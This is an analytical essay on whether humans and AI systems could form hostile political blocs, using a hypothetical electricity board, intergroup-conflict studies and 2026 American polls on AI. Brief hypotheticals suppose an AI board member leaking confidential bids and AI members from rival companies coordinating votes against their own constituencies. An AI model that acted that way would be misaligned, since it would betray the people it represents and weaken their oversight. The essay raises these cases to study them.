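Both conversations that broke expectations narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them made participants feel 4.3 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and talking to an ally who disagreed made them feel 2.3 degrees cooler towards their own. Participants' positions on the issue barely moved, but their view of where the parties stood changed. After talking to an agreeing opponent, they placed the other party 11 points closer to themselves on a 100-point scale.

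This is roughly what the substance account predicts. People learned that the other side was closer to them than they had thought, and liked it better. An identity account could also explain the result, since a party label that no longer predicts what people think is less useful for sorting them into "us" and "them". The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the same conversation changed both how close the other side seemed and how well the party label seemed to predict people's views.

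The last two columns of the table bear more directly on the dispute. Participants were far more satisfied with an opponent who agreed with them than with an ally who did not, so agreement mattered more than party for how pleasant they found the conversation. Party mattered more for their willingness to discuss politics in future. That may be partly because the question, as Kim and colleagues describe it, was about the group that the chatbot represented, and partisans were presumably less keen to talk to their opponents before the experiment began.

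The least reliable result is that an opponent who disagreed also seemed to narrow the gap. This effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and the chatbot's instructions to stay civil may also have contributed to it. An ally's disagreement affected Democrats but had no significant effect on Republicans, while an opponent's agreement affected both.

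Hardly any of these effects lasted. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, the gap between the parties no longer differed between the groups. The only effect that remained was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still placed their own party about 4 points further from themselves.

Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but the conversation still changed how they felt about human voters. They apparently treated the chatbot as a spokesman for the party it claimed to belong to. An AI member of the electricity board that represented the tenants might similarly improve or worsen people's feelings about tenants. But every partner in the experiment was an AI, so the results do not show whether people would react differently to the same opinions from a human.

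### When an issue creates new camps

American parties are more than 150 years old, so we can't directly observe whether their members disagreed before they came to dislike each other. Two recent cases offer better evidence, because the camps formed within a few years around a single question. Neumann describes identification with such opinion camps as a mix of disagreement, emotion and a wish to signal one's identity.

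*Divided by the Vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2021) used surveys and experiments to examine how Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union affected voters on each side. Many had come to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers, and said that this was personally important to them. These groups cut across the parties, since both Conservative and Labour voters had split over the question. The study measured each camp's stereotypes of the other, its prejudice against the other's members, and its biases in judging events. On these measures, the divide between Leavers and Remainers was as intense as the one between party supporters.

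The Brexit referendum shows that a new division can quickly become as bitter as an old one, even without a party's history or organization. But besides giving people a label, the referendum forced them to choose between two answers, produced a winner and a loser, and was followed by years of argument about what the result meant. We also cannot use the case to separate group identity from the substance of the disagreement, because calling somebody a Remainer states their position. It is better evidence about the order of events, since the disagreement came first and the group feeling grew around it.

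The second case is vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Discriminatory attitudes against unvaccinated people during the pandemic*, Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen (2023) ran experiments with 15,233 people in 21 countries. Participants judged fictional people who differed in vaccination status and other characteristics. The researchers measured dislike, negative stereotypes, and the wish to keep people out of one's family or deny them political rights.

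In every country studied except Hungary and Romania, vaccinated participants discriminated against the unvaccinated about as strongly as people commonly discriminate against immigrants and minorities. Unvaccinated participants showed almost no such attitudes towards the vaccinated, except in Germany and the United States, where they felt some dislike.

This one-sidedness is hard to explain if people simply favour their own camp, because then both sides should have disliked each other. The unvaccinated were also the smaller and more criticized group, and Mummendey and Otten's review found that being in such a group tended to make people more willing to harm others. Bor and colleagues attribute the result to anger at free-riders. In their account, vaccinated people thought they had helped control the epidemic while others benefited without doing their part. The discrimination was stronger in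 countries with stronger norms of cooperation, which supports this explanation. If it is right, people were reacting to conduct, and the label mattered because it stood for that conduct.

### What the accounts predict about humans and AI systems

No experiment has yet tested the two accounts with humans and AI systems in politics, but the accounts make different predictions about the electricity board.

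| Situation | Identity account | Substance account |
|---|---|---|
| An AI member votes with the households | Residents remain cool towards it | Residents like it about as much as a human who votes the same way |
| A human member votes for cheap data-centre power | Residents forgive her more readily than an AI member | Residents dislike her about as much as an AI member |
| Both sides settle on a compromise over rates | Most of the dislike remains | Much of the dislike fades |
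| Nobody knows which members are AI systems | Dislike between humans and machines has nothing to attach to | Dislike follows the votes |

Researchers could test the first two rows now with the designs they have used to study parties. They would describe fictional board members, independently vary whether each is a human or an AI and how each votes, and ask participants to rate them. Wingen's studies and the experiment on opinion-matched AI assistants had no human for comparison, so they don't show how far agreement would close the gap between humans and machines.

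The answer might also change over time. For generations, Americans have had a definite idea of what "Republican" means, but few people could say which electricity board policies an AI system would favor. At first, residents would have to guess, perhaps from what they know about the companies that build AI systems. Their dislike would then depend on the positions they imagined, and a few surprising votes might correct it, much as the agreeing chatbot changed what people thought of the other party.

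If the votes kept splitting the same way, however, cheap power for data centres could become an AI-branded position, in Dias and Lelkes's sense. A human member who supported it for ordinary reasons, such as jobs, might then seem to have defected to the AI side. A compromise on rates would be harder to reach, because people would treat agreeing to it as a sign of whose side someone was on. The Brexit case suggests that a few years of public argument may be enough to cause this.

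The vaccination case suggests another source of dislike that does not depend on policy distance or team loyalty. Residents might see AI members as free-riders if, for example, those members helped set rates they never had to pay. This complaint would be about the board's rules, so a rule that made AI members bear some of the cost could address it. If the dislike came from group identity, such a rule would change little.

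Mason's argument implies that all of these predictions would depend heavily on whether the division between humans and machines cut across existing divisions or lined up with them. If one party championed AI representation and the other opposed it, people could dislike AI systems because they associated them with the opposing party. The anger would then be mostly between humans, even if it was about AI.

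## Is a salient label enough to produce hostile blocs?

American parties have leaders, campaigns and a long history, so party politics can't show what a label does by itself. The strong claim about humans and AI systems is that the label would be enough, so that once people have the human/machine line firmly in mind, any difference of interests will turn the two sides into hostile blocs that accept losses to hold each other back. A short calculation about the electricity board shows how much ill will it would take for them to accept such losses.

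### The price of refusing a good deal

Suppose the board supplies two constituencies, humans and AI systems, with 50 units of public electricity each. A new deal would give the humans 55 units and the AI systems 70. Humans who care only about their own share would accept, because 55 is more than 50.

Now suppose that each human also minds being behind, so the value she puts on any outcome falls by *w* times the gap between the AI systems' share and her own side's. If *w* is 1, each unit of the gap bothers her as much as losing a unit of electricity. Today there is no gap, so today's arrangement is worth 50 to her. The deal creates a gap of 15 and is worth 55 − 15*w*. She refuses it if *w* is more than one third, because it is then worth less than 50.

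The same reasoning applies to any deal that leaves the humans better off but behind the AIs. She refuses the deal once *w* exceeds her own side's gain divided by the new gap.

| Humans get | AI systems get | Gap | Humans refuse if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 55 | 70 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 55 | 100 | 45 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 65 | 5 | 2 |

The deal in the last row distributes the same 125 units as the original, but a human would have to care about the gap six times as much to refuse it. A board that wanted the deal accepted could therefore make agreement much more likely by moving five units.

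Chen and Li used games played for money to estimate a weight for envy that works the same way as *w*. It was about 0.11 when the player who was ahead belonged to the other group and about 0.01 when that player belonged to the participant's own group. At 0.11, the electricity deal is worth about 53.3 units, so a typical participant would accept it, and would do so until the AI systems' share approached 100. Group membership raised the weight by about 0.1, less than a third of the weight at which a participant would reject the deal.

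Some people care much more than average about the gap between groups. In Tajfel's best-known table, each step to the right gave the ingroup member one more point and the outgroup member two more. A person who weighs points and gaps as described here moves left only if *w* is above 1, so maximum differentiation implies three times the weight that the electricity deal requires. In Blank's experiment, getting the widest lead was the strongest motive for 7 of 32 people, or about 22 percent.

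The same feelings can have very different effects depending on the voting rule. Suppose 22 percent of humans would refuse the deal, and the board's seven human members are drawn at random. The deal will fail about 5 percent of the time if a majority of them can approve it, and about 82 percent of the time if each of them has a veto.

All these estimates come from humans dealing with humans, mostly over small sums. The stakes make no difference in the formula, since multiplying every share by a thousand leaves the threshold at one third, but they may affect real people's choices. People give up more by holding out for a lead when the prize is electricity than when it is a fraction of a penny, which should make them less willing to do it. The Bangkok results fit this, because bare labels produced almost no discrimination there even with a large sum to divide. But a large lead for AI systems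 could also frighten people in a way that a lead of a few points cannot.

Nobody seems to have measured *w* towards AI systems. In the bargaining game, players offered less to opponents labelled AI, which might mean that *w* is higher towards AI systems than towards humans, but those players may just have expected a machine to settle for less.

Refusing the deal also doesn't prove hostility. A resident may vote no because she expects a better offer, or because she thinks the split is unfair and would also reject it if factory owners got the 70 units. She may also worry about what the AI systems would do with their lead. If each unit of lead let them win 0.4 units from households in later votes, households would lose 6 units to the gap of 15, more than the 5 they gain. A resident who cared only about her own bill would then act as if *w* were 0.4.

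An experiment could separate these motives by offering people the same deal with either AI systems or human factory owners on the other side, and varying whether a bigger share brings influence over later votes. The effect of the label alone would be the difference in *w* between the two counterparties when shares bring no influence.

### What turned summer campers into enemies

Muzafer Sherif's camp studies are the classic evidence that competition makes groups hostile. In 1954 his team brought 22 boys of about 11 to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They chose boys who didn't know each other and had similar backgrounds, so that old quarrels or religious differences could not explain the results. The boys lived in two groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers and soon had their own leaders, symbols and territory. The staff then held contests with trophies and pocket knives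 for the winners and nothing for the losers. The groups traded insults, raided each other's quarters and fought, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, thought they could fairly easily have created harmony between the groups of boys right after the groups formed, when each already had its own identity. If so, the groups' names and symbols had not yet made the boys enemies. The researchers never tested this, because they went straight on to the contests.

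Once the boys were hostile, bringing them together did not help. The staff arranged seven meetings, including meals, a film show and a firecracker session on the Fourth of July, and the boys mostly used them to jeer and throw food. At one meeting, a Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand and dropped his, and most of his group did the same. The staff then secretly cut off the camp's drinking water, so that both groups had a reason to find the fault together. After a series of shared problems like this, boys from the two groups became friends.

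At Sherif's previous camp, in New York State in 1953, all the boys lived together and made friends before the staff split them into Panthers and Pythons. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, point out that these boys competed too, but remained good sports and helped each other. They see the same pattern in Tyerman and Spencer's (1983) British study of scouts who already knew each other well. Solidarity within the scouts' groups fell during the camp, although Sherif's theory predicted that it would rise.

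Gina Perry, a psychologist who interviewed former campers and staff, found that the adults had interfered a good deal. When the Panthers and Pythons failed to become enemies, some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping its owners would blame the other group. According to Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, one dismayed colleague compared the study to watching a rat in a maze: "But you don't push the rat." For Robbers Cave, the researchers chose athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive. Staff inflated scores to increase the rivalry, supplied the matches for the flag burning and let the Eagles win because they feared the boys would otherwise go home. Perry also cites Michael Billig's remark that the adults were a third group in the experiments.

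These findings weaken the claim that competition alone makes groups hostile. They fit better with the claim that competition does so when people in charge encourage hostility and no earlier friendships stand in the way. They also make the strong claim about labels harder to defend, because the Panthers and Pythons had names, teams and prizes to compete for, and still needed encouragement to become hostile.

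Sherif's team ended the hostility at their first camp, in 1949, by giving both groups a common enemy. They rejected this method at Robbers Cave because it "necessarily implies widening the area of conflict". The same objection applies to the hope that robots will unite humanity.

### Allies in Zambia, adversaries in Malawi

The groups at Sherif's camps were a few days old, whereas the Chewa and the Tumbuka, who live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, have long-standing identities. In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Posner documents that the cultural differences between them are identical in both countries. But the two groups are political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia.

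Posner attributes this to group size. In Malawi, both peoples are large relative to the population, so a politician can build a serious bid for power on the votes of either. In Zambia, both are small. A politician who appealed only to the Tumbuka would have little chance of winning, so it makes more sense to appeal to Chewa and Tumbuka together, as people from the east of the country. People in both countries know who is Chewa and who is Tumbuka, but politicians have reason to campaign on the difference only in Malawi.

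A comparison of two countries can't rule out every other explanation. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, promoted the Chewa language and identity during his three decades in power, and his policies may have caused much of the resentment. On Posner's reasoning, Banda's strategy was worthwhile only because there were so many Chewa. Both explanations count against the claim that a salient label is enough to produce hostile blocs, since the same label led to opposite results depending on what politicians could gain from it.

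The two cases also show that salience can be a result of political conflict as well as a cause. If Malawi's politicians kept the distinction in people's minds because they could win votes with it, we can't infer much about which came first from finding a salient label where groups are hostile. Residents might likewise start to think of the board's AI members mainly as machines because a campaign had taught them to.

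### Why ethnic neighbours rarely fight

James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 1996 that peaceful and even cooperative relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence, so researchers get a misleading picture when they focus on the places where violence happened. They wanted to explain why quarrels between individuals so rarely grow into quarrels between groups.

In Fearon and Laitin's model, people usually know which members of their own group are honest, but can't easily tell members of the other group apart. A trader cheated by someone from the other group may not recognize him later, and may be tempted to treat everyone in his group as a cheat. Fearon and Laitin showed that cooperation can survive in two ways. In one, people stay honest because they fear that any dispute will spiral into a feud between the groups. In the other, which they call in-group policing,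 the trader's group ignores the offence because it expects the cheat's own group to punish him.

Policing is safer because fear of a feud keeps the peace only while nobody cheats or seems to have cheated. A single misunderstanding could start the feud.

Policing might also work if an AI member of the electricity board leaked confidential bids. Residents could not easily tell whether other AI systems had the same fault. The company that built the system could check more easily, using its records of what the system did, and could then withdraw or retrain it. If residents trusted the company to do this, they would have less reason to turn against the other AI members. But the company might prefer to hide the leak, so residents would need a way to check. Researchers could test this by telling people about such a leak, telling only some of them that the company withdrew the system, and measuring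 everyone's trust in unrelated AI systems.

Similarly, Fearon and Laitin (2003) found in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* that countries with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to suffer significant civil violence, after accounting for income per person. This is weaker evidence about hostile blocs than about violence, because such blocs can dominate a country's politics for decades without violence. The groups living peacefully in the 1996 paper may also dislike each other at election time.

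### Could the same conditions hold between humans and AI systems?

Hostility between human groups has usually needed more than a label. Contributing factors include competition, leaders who gain from the division, group sizes or rules that make the division politically useful, and a lack of ties between the groups.

Competition is the easiest of these conditions to imagine between humans and AI systems, because electricity that goes to a data centre cannot also heat a home, and seats on a board are limited. Hostility may not require competition for anything material. Abbink and Harris cite a study by Weisel and Böhm that found pronounced hatred between supporters of rival football clubs. A history of conflict makes hostility worse. In another study they cite, members of small-scale societies in Ethiopia put more into a contest against a team from a society that theirs had fought.

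Yet humans and AI systems could also gain from many of the same things, such as cheaper power or a reliable grid. They might have to repair a failing grid together, as the rival groups at Robbers Cave did with the broken water supply. If the board split into humans and machines only when it divided a fixed supply, competition would be the likely cause. If it also split over repairs that would benefit everybody, competition alone couldn't explain the split.

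Leaders could gain from campaigning on the division between humans and AI systems even before any AI system could vote or run for office. At the height of the Thai conflict, the Red and Yellow Shirts built their movements partly on accusing each other of favouring their own people, and a campaign against AI systems could easily accuse them of the same thing. But a candidate who appeals to "humans" is addressing every voter, including her opponent's supporters, so the appeal would give her an advantage only if she could portray her opponent as siding with the machines.

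Whether a label produces blocs also depends on how easily each group can organize. James Fearon's *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together* (2013) discusses Robert Bates's argument that a shared language and culture make ethnic coalitions easier to build, because members can communicate and so coordinate more easily. By this standard, humans as a whole would be very hard to organize. AI systems might be easier, since they can exchange messages quickly and copies of one model tend to respond alike. So a bloc might form on the AI side first, and human politicians could then point to it. It would be evidence of such a bloc if AI members from competing companies coordinated their votes on issues where their assigned constituencies disagree. If each AI member voted with its own constituency, easy communication would not have produced a bloc.

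The number of AI members would affect whether humans gain by uniting against them. Suppose the board has nine members and 90 units of electricity that a majority can divide among its own constituencies. If two members are AI systems, a bloc of all seven humans would get about 13 units each, but a bare majority of five would get 18 each. A tenant would therefore do better with two other tenants and both AI members than with every human on the board. If four members were AI systems, the five humans would be exactly the majority they needed, and an all-human bloc would do as well as any other coalition.

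On this reasoning, a board with a few AI seats would be like Zambia, and one with nearly half its seats held by AIs would be more like Malawi. But politicians can also win votes by attacking a group too small to be worth courting. Abbink and Harris cite research in Slovakia in which destructive behaviour spread more easily when its target was an ethnic minority.

Voting rules could also change the result. Reserving seats for AI systems and having each side vote separately would reward candidates who appealed only to their own kind. Requiring every majority to include members of both kinds would reward candidates who found allies on the other side, but it would also give a determined minority a veto. Counting AI systems is another problem, because a company can copy a model within minutes, while the Tumbuka can't change their share of the population that fast. If every copy had a vote, humans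 could expect to become a permanent minority, which would give them a good reason to unite even if they didn't dislike AI systems. An early sign of blocs would be that winning majorities no longer included both humans and AI systems after several years.

Ties between humans and AI systems could easily exist, because an AI system can represent tenants, work for a hospital or belong to a firm's sales team. Sherif's 1953 camp suggests that it matters whether ties form before the division, since friendships there came before the teams. If people worked with AI systems for years before meeting them as political opponents, the division might never become as bitter as at Robbers Cave. If they first encountered AI systems as rivals for power or jobs, later contact might help as little as the shared meals and films did there.

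The tie has to last through the conflict, though. A nurse may like the diagnostic system she works with and still vote against AI representation, just as people make exceptions for a friend from a group they dislike. To test this, researchers could follow the same people before and after their workplace introduced AI colleagues, and ask how they would vote on a deal like the one above. If a nurse's *w* fell only when the other side included her own colleague, the tie would be personal and would do little to prevent blocs.

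### A label that never changes

The best argument that a salient label is enough to produce hostile blocs is that the human/machine label would differ from the labels in the experiments. Participants in the Klee group weren't born into it and stopped being members when they left the laboratory, whereas humans and AI systems cannot switch sides. Disclosure rules could make the label visible in every conversation. The label would also stand for real differences, since AI systems run on electricity, can have copies, and don't need housing or pensions. Minimal groups have no such differences in interests, so the laboratory results might greatly understate the label's effect.

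Fearon's paper adds a reason why permanence might matter. When politics is mainly about handing out public money, a winning coalition wants to keep others from joining, since each new member reduces everyone's share. If a party hands out money to its members, outsiders can join the party to get some. A person can't become an AI system, or the other way round, so the human/machine line would be a very reliable way to exclude outsiders.

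Permanent labels alone can't be enough to produce hostile blocs, however. Nearly all Chewa and Tumbuka keep their group names for life, and the two groups have different customs and languages, but in Zambia this did not make them enemies. Other permanent differences, such as being left-handed or right-handed, have no political importance. A group boundary is useful only to people who have something to divide and enough members to win it.

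The argument from real differences is harder to answer. Chewa and Tumbuka farmers want much the same things from a government, such as good roads and fair prices. If AI systems and humans wanted different things on most issues, they would oppose each other in vote after vote, and few on either side would have a reason to switch. The human/machine division alone might then create competition between the groups and weaken the ties between them. Whether AI systems would have such interests is unknown, since their developers and operators largely decide what they pursue.

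Repetition could also turn a harmless gap into a dangerous one. If the board passed the original deal and then nine more like it, each adding 5 units for humans and 20 for AI systems, the humans would have 100 units and the AI systems 250. Under the formula, the tenth deal is no harder to accept than the first, because it offers the same gain for the same increase in the gap. A sensible resident might still reject the fifth if she thought the side with far more electricity would soon be able to write the rules. Her refusal would look like hostility to AI systems, but she would vote the same way against any group growing that fast, and a firm limit on what the other side could do with its share might change her mind.

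## Is a human/machine divide forming in public opinion?

Opinion polls are the nearest evidence of how the public would react to an AI member of an electricity board, since nobody can yet observe residents voting on one. Most recent polls are American. They show widespread unease about AI, but people can be uneasy about a technology without seeing machines as an opposing group.

### How Americans feel about AI

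According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by 2023 and has hardly changed since. Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. Fear of job losses has grown, however. In Pew's survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64 percent in 2024.

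Americans are using AI much more, but their opinion of it has stayed low. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February. They found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. Only 16 percent expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected it to be bad. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, which 23 percent expected to be good and 31 percent expected to be bad.

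This combination is unusual because people normally keep their distance from an outgroup they dislike. Yet in Pew's survey, 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent, or roughly ten million people, used them for companionship. Using a product is different from accepting someone as an equal, though, and these figures are weak evidence of whether the same people would want an AI system on a public board.

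### What the polls measure

People think of different things when pollsters ask about "AI". Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked which technology came to mind first. About three in ten respondents named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, and 7 percent images and videos. One person's low opinion of AI could therefore come from annoyance at fake videos, and another's from films such as *The Terminator*.

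Most poll questions are about what the technology does or who controls it. In the same February survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. Low confidence in companies is a judgement of people. The view that AI is advancing too quickly could be about the technology or the people who control it, and somebody might say the same of social media or genetic engineering without seeing either as a social group.

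Questions about control come closer to the human/machine divide. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. These respondents see AI as something that can act against humans, which is a realistic threat in intergroup threat theory.

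Still, nearly everybody would want nuclear reactors under human control too. The answers would be better evidence of group feeling if people also objected to AI systems they considered safe.

In early March 2026, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters for their views of AI, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, the immigration enforcement agency and Iran, among others. According to The Washington Times (2026), 26 percent had a favourable view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. Only Iran had a lower favourable share, at 8 percent. The format resembles a feeling thermometer, and a low rating is ambiguous in the same way.

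Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* is more relevant to political power. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. But an AI board member would have only one vote among several. People might also object to one unsupervised human deciding on parole, so a pollster would have to ask about both cases to learn how much of the objection is to machines.

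"Clanker", a *Star Wars* word for droids, became a popular online insult for robots and chatbots in 2025. It borrows the form of a slur, which is normally aimed at members of a group. But people also swear at their printers, and part of the joke is that a machine can't be offended, so the insult may be no better evidence of a divide than ratings are. It would be stronger evidence if people who used the word also gave up something of their own to keep a machine from benefiting.

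Pollsters could distinguish these attitudes by asking for separate thermometer ratings of AI systems, the companies that build them, and people who use AI at work. If respondents who rated the companies warmly still rated the systems coldly, that would suggest that they dislike the machines themselves.

### Where the parties agree

If AI became a cause of one political party, hostility to machines could merge with the existing hostility between parties. So far the parties mostly lean the same way on AI, though by different margins.

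In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) reported that majorities of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The table compares Democrats and Republicans on several questions.

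| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) | 51% | 50% |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, 2025 | 60% | 53% |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) | 45% | 38% |
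| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |

Eichen and colleagues also report that party made no significant difference to support for regulation after they controlled for education, income, age, ideology and other characteristics. This is limited evidence that the parties agree, because ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States and the analysis compares Democrats and Republicans with the same ideology. The 12-point gap between the two parties overall remains.

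Democrats have also replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI, according to the 2026 polls. Republicans were more likely to be concerned from 2021 until recently. By June 2025, the Pew analysis in the table found no difference, because concern had risen from 31 to 51 percent among Democrats since 2021 and fallen by 9 points among Republicans since 2023.

The partisan gap in trust in the government reversed even more clearly. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in between, and the simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency.

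Views of AI companies followed a similar course. In 2024, about 60 percent of both Democrats and Republicans doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years later, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans did. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same split in a survey of corporate reputations by Axios and Harris, and noted that the new administration had reversed earlier oversight and promoted AI. These attitudes are about the people in charge of AI, and they might shift again with another change of president.

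Neither party has yet won over the people who worry about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party would handle it better. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters, 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI.

The near-consensus on human control also gives a candidate little to campaign on, unless she can portray her opponent as siding with the machines.

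### Where beliefs about AI follow party lines

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), by Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues, points to more division. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose economically from AI, with questions on prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them.

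The researchers then used latent class analysis, which sorts people by the pattern of their answers to many questions. It would probably group together people who expect AI to worsen products, harm consumers and replace workers, whatever their age or income. The analysis produced four types of belief, one of them strongly supportive of AI. A significant share of respondents saw AI as a threat.

These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that people who felt threatened preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, such as through retraining. Borwein and colleagues found that the beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

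This finding is compatible with the polls in which the parties agree. Two people can both be more concerned than excited about AI, while one wants to ban automated checkouts and the other wants to retrain the cashiers. They would give the same answer to a general question about concern but different answers to a question about policy.

A statistically clear division can also be small. In a sample of 6,000 people split evenly between two parties, a gap of three percentage points would be statistically significant. In Annenberg's figures in the table, 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans expect AI to harm the country, so knowing someone's party is hardly enough to guess their opinion. "Polarized along party lines" can therefore describe a pattern much weaker than the mutual dislike between Democrats and Republicans.

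Party seems to matter most on questions of work. *The Politics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that 30 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. This gap was too small to distinguish from chance after adjusting for education, and it reversed after also adjusting for occupation and industry. However, a party difference in the perceived risk of losing one's job remained after accounting for such characteristics.

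So the partisan dispute is largely about what employers will do with AI and how the government should respond. The groups that stand to gain or lose are workers, consumers and companies. Nobody has yet tracked these beliefs consistently over time, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. The project, led by Beatrice Magistro, who worked on the 2026 study, will survey 2,000 people four times over 18 months, which should show whether the camps are moving apart.

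### Data centres in the 2026 elections

The conflict between households and data centres on the imaginary electricity board became a real election issue in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters in its exit polls said data centres were a major factor for them, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, made the issue central to their campaigns.

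Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre near their homes, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For these voters, party loyalty or other issues outweighed the objection. An exit poll can't show how many others switched parties because of data centres.

Local voters also decided directly on data centres, in ballot measures that the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes as the closest AI came to being on the ballot. The vast majority of the proposed restrictions passed, but Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, notes that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

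These votes do not show that people were voting against machines. Earlier CBS polling found that people worried about the effects on the environment and local resources, and they might object to an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. But opinions of AI seem to play some part, since voters who thought AI would help society were more open to having a data centre nearby. Fear of higher electricity bills could also have led people to think worse of AI. To separate views of AI from worries about local effects, a pollster could describe the same building, with the same power use, as either an AI data centre or a factory and compare the opposition.

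### A dispute between humans over what AI systems are

Humans might also become divided among themselves over AI systems. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has warned of social division between people who believe that AI systems are sentient and people who do not. The believers might come to see the skeptics as cruel, and the skeptics might see the believers as deluded or willing to risk human interests for the sake of software.

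Opinions were already divided before the current generation of chatbots. In Anthis and colleagues' 2023 survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were sentient, and Ladak's work on substratism showed that people also differ in how much they devalue AI. People who use chatbots for companionship may be early supporters of AI rights, though Pew's figures don't show their views on this.

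The Brexit referendum is probably the best precedent for how opinions about AI sentience could turn into camps. People who are unsure can stay unsure while nothing depends on the answer. A proposal to give AI systems seats or legal rights would force a choice, as the referendum did. No measurement yet exists that could settle the question of sentience afterwards, so each camp could go on believing that the evidence was on its side.

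Such a dispute would have humans on both sides. Suppose that one in five people supported AI representation, and that the seven human members of the electricity board were a random sample of the public. The AI members would then have at least one human ally about 79 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). The real share of supporters might be much lower, because people who believe AI systems are sentient don't necessarily want them to vote. But even a few allies would make it harder for residents to see every vote as humans against machines.

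The data contain little evidence of this quarrel. The 2026 elections were fought over data centres rather than rights for AI systems, and the polls above are about jobs, regulation and control. A vote or court case on the legal status of AI could change this quickly.

### Which divides are largest so far

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's tables let readers compare several divides in opinion on whether AI will have a positive or negative effect on the country over the next decade. The last column is the positive share minus the negative share.

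| Group | Positive | Negative | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 9% | 53% | −44 |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 32% | −11 |
| Non-users of AI | 11% | 46% | −35 |
| Heavy users of AI | 23% | 34% | −11 |
| Democrats | 13% | 45% | −32 |
| Republicans | 21% | 38% | −17 |

The balance differs by 33 points between the youngest and oldest adults, 24 points between non-users and heavy users, and 15 points between the parties. The smaller groups had only about 200 to 300 respondents each, so the order of these gaps is uncertain. The gaps also depend on the question. When Pew asked in June about AI in daily life, 55 percent of adults under 30 and 59 percent of those over 64 were more concerned than excited. Young people seem especially pessimistic about where AI is heading, but about as uneasy as older adults about using it now.

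Heavy users may view AI more favorably because contact with it improves their opinion, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it often. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older adults, yet the youngest are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. A student who uses a chatbot every day may find it helpful and still expect it to take the job she is studying for.

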